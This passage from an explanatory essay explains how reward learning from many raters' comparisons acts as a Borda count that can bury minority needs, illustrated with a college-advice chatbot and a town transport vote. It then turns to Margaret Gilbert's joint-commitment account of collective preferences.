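When chatbot developers train one reward function on many people's comparisons, they combine those people's wants using a voting rule, whether or not they think of it that way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out which rule this is in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the data, such as who made them, on what day or by what standard.

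They imagine a company whose chatbot helps American school students apply to college. It asks users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The richer students gain slightly, while poorer ones lose information they badly need.

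Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks replies by Borda count. Each reply's position depends on how often people prefer it to the alternatives, averaged over everyone in the data. Suppose 80% of users are well off, and that the chatbot has three possible replies with these values to each group:

| Reply | Value to well-off users | Value to low-income users | Average value | Comparisons won |
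|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant information | 0 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Essay advice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 90% |
| Campus tours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |

Grant information has the highest average value, but it comes last because only a fifth of users pick it. If it were worth 2.5 to low-income users instead of 20, every comparison would come out the same, but its average value would be the lowest of the three. The data can't distinguish these cases because each comparison records which reply a user prefers, but not how strongly they prefer it or who they are.

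The order of two options in a Borda ranking also depends on which other options are listed. Suppose 60% of a town prefers a bypass to a bus and 40% prefers the bus, so the bypass wins. The council then adds a minibus, which everybody ranks just below the bus. For every 100 residents, the bypass now gets 120 points, the bus 60 + 80 = 140 and the minibus 40. The bus wins, though nobody has changed their mind. The bypass's supporters can make it win again by pretending to prefer the minibus to the bus, which cuts the bus to 80 points and raises the minibus only to 100. The way the council combines answers can therefore make the answers less reliable. Siththaranjan and colleagues draw the same lesson for chatbots, where raters who understand the method have a reason to misreport.

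They suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. A reply giving grant information would then have a very wide range, so developers could see that a single average was hiding different groups. When they tried this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without anyone pointing it out. It can't determine whose wants should prevail. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, observe that common training methods still often assume all raters have the same preferences.

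### Preferences that belong to the group

All these rules start from individuals' wants and try to build a collective one. Margaret Gilbert (2001), in *Collective preferences, obligations, and rational choice*, asks whether a group can have a preference that doesn't reduce to its members' preferences in this way. Ordinary speech suggests that it can. Someone may say that her ideal walk would follow rougher paths than her family prefers as a family, and every other member might say something similar. The family would then prefer smooth paths although nobody in it does.

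Gilbert's wider work explains such cases by joint commitment. The members have each openly shown that they are ready to prefer smooth paths as a body, and none of them can cancel this alone. If the father sets off up a rocky track, the others can complain that he is breaking an understanding, even if they would privately enjoy the climb. Guala's account of group preferences requires less. If a choir keeps choosing Russian music for years without ever discussing it, Guala could say that it prefers Russian music, even if none of the singers has noticed. On Gilbert's account, the choir has no such preference until its members jointly commit to one.

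Joint commitment could give Nora, Ben and the widower a collective will even though their preferences form a cycle. If they agree to draw lots and the bus wins, the three of them have together settled on the bus, though two of them would rather have the bypass. Nobody could have predicted this from their separate wants, noticed or unnoticed. It is much less clear that millions of strangers ever make such a commitment, and where they haven't, a government has no collective preference to follow on Gilbert's account.

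The widower's want for company has no direct part in such a commitment, because he can't openly offer to share a preference he doesn't know he has. But it can still influence what he agrees to. If the family next door asks him to join their Sunday walks and he says yes, thinking he needs the exercise, he has committed himself to the walks, and the family may fairly knock on his door when he is late.
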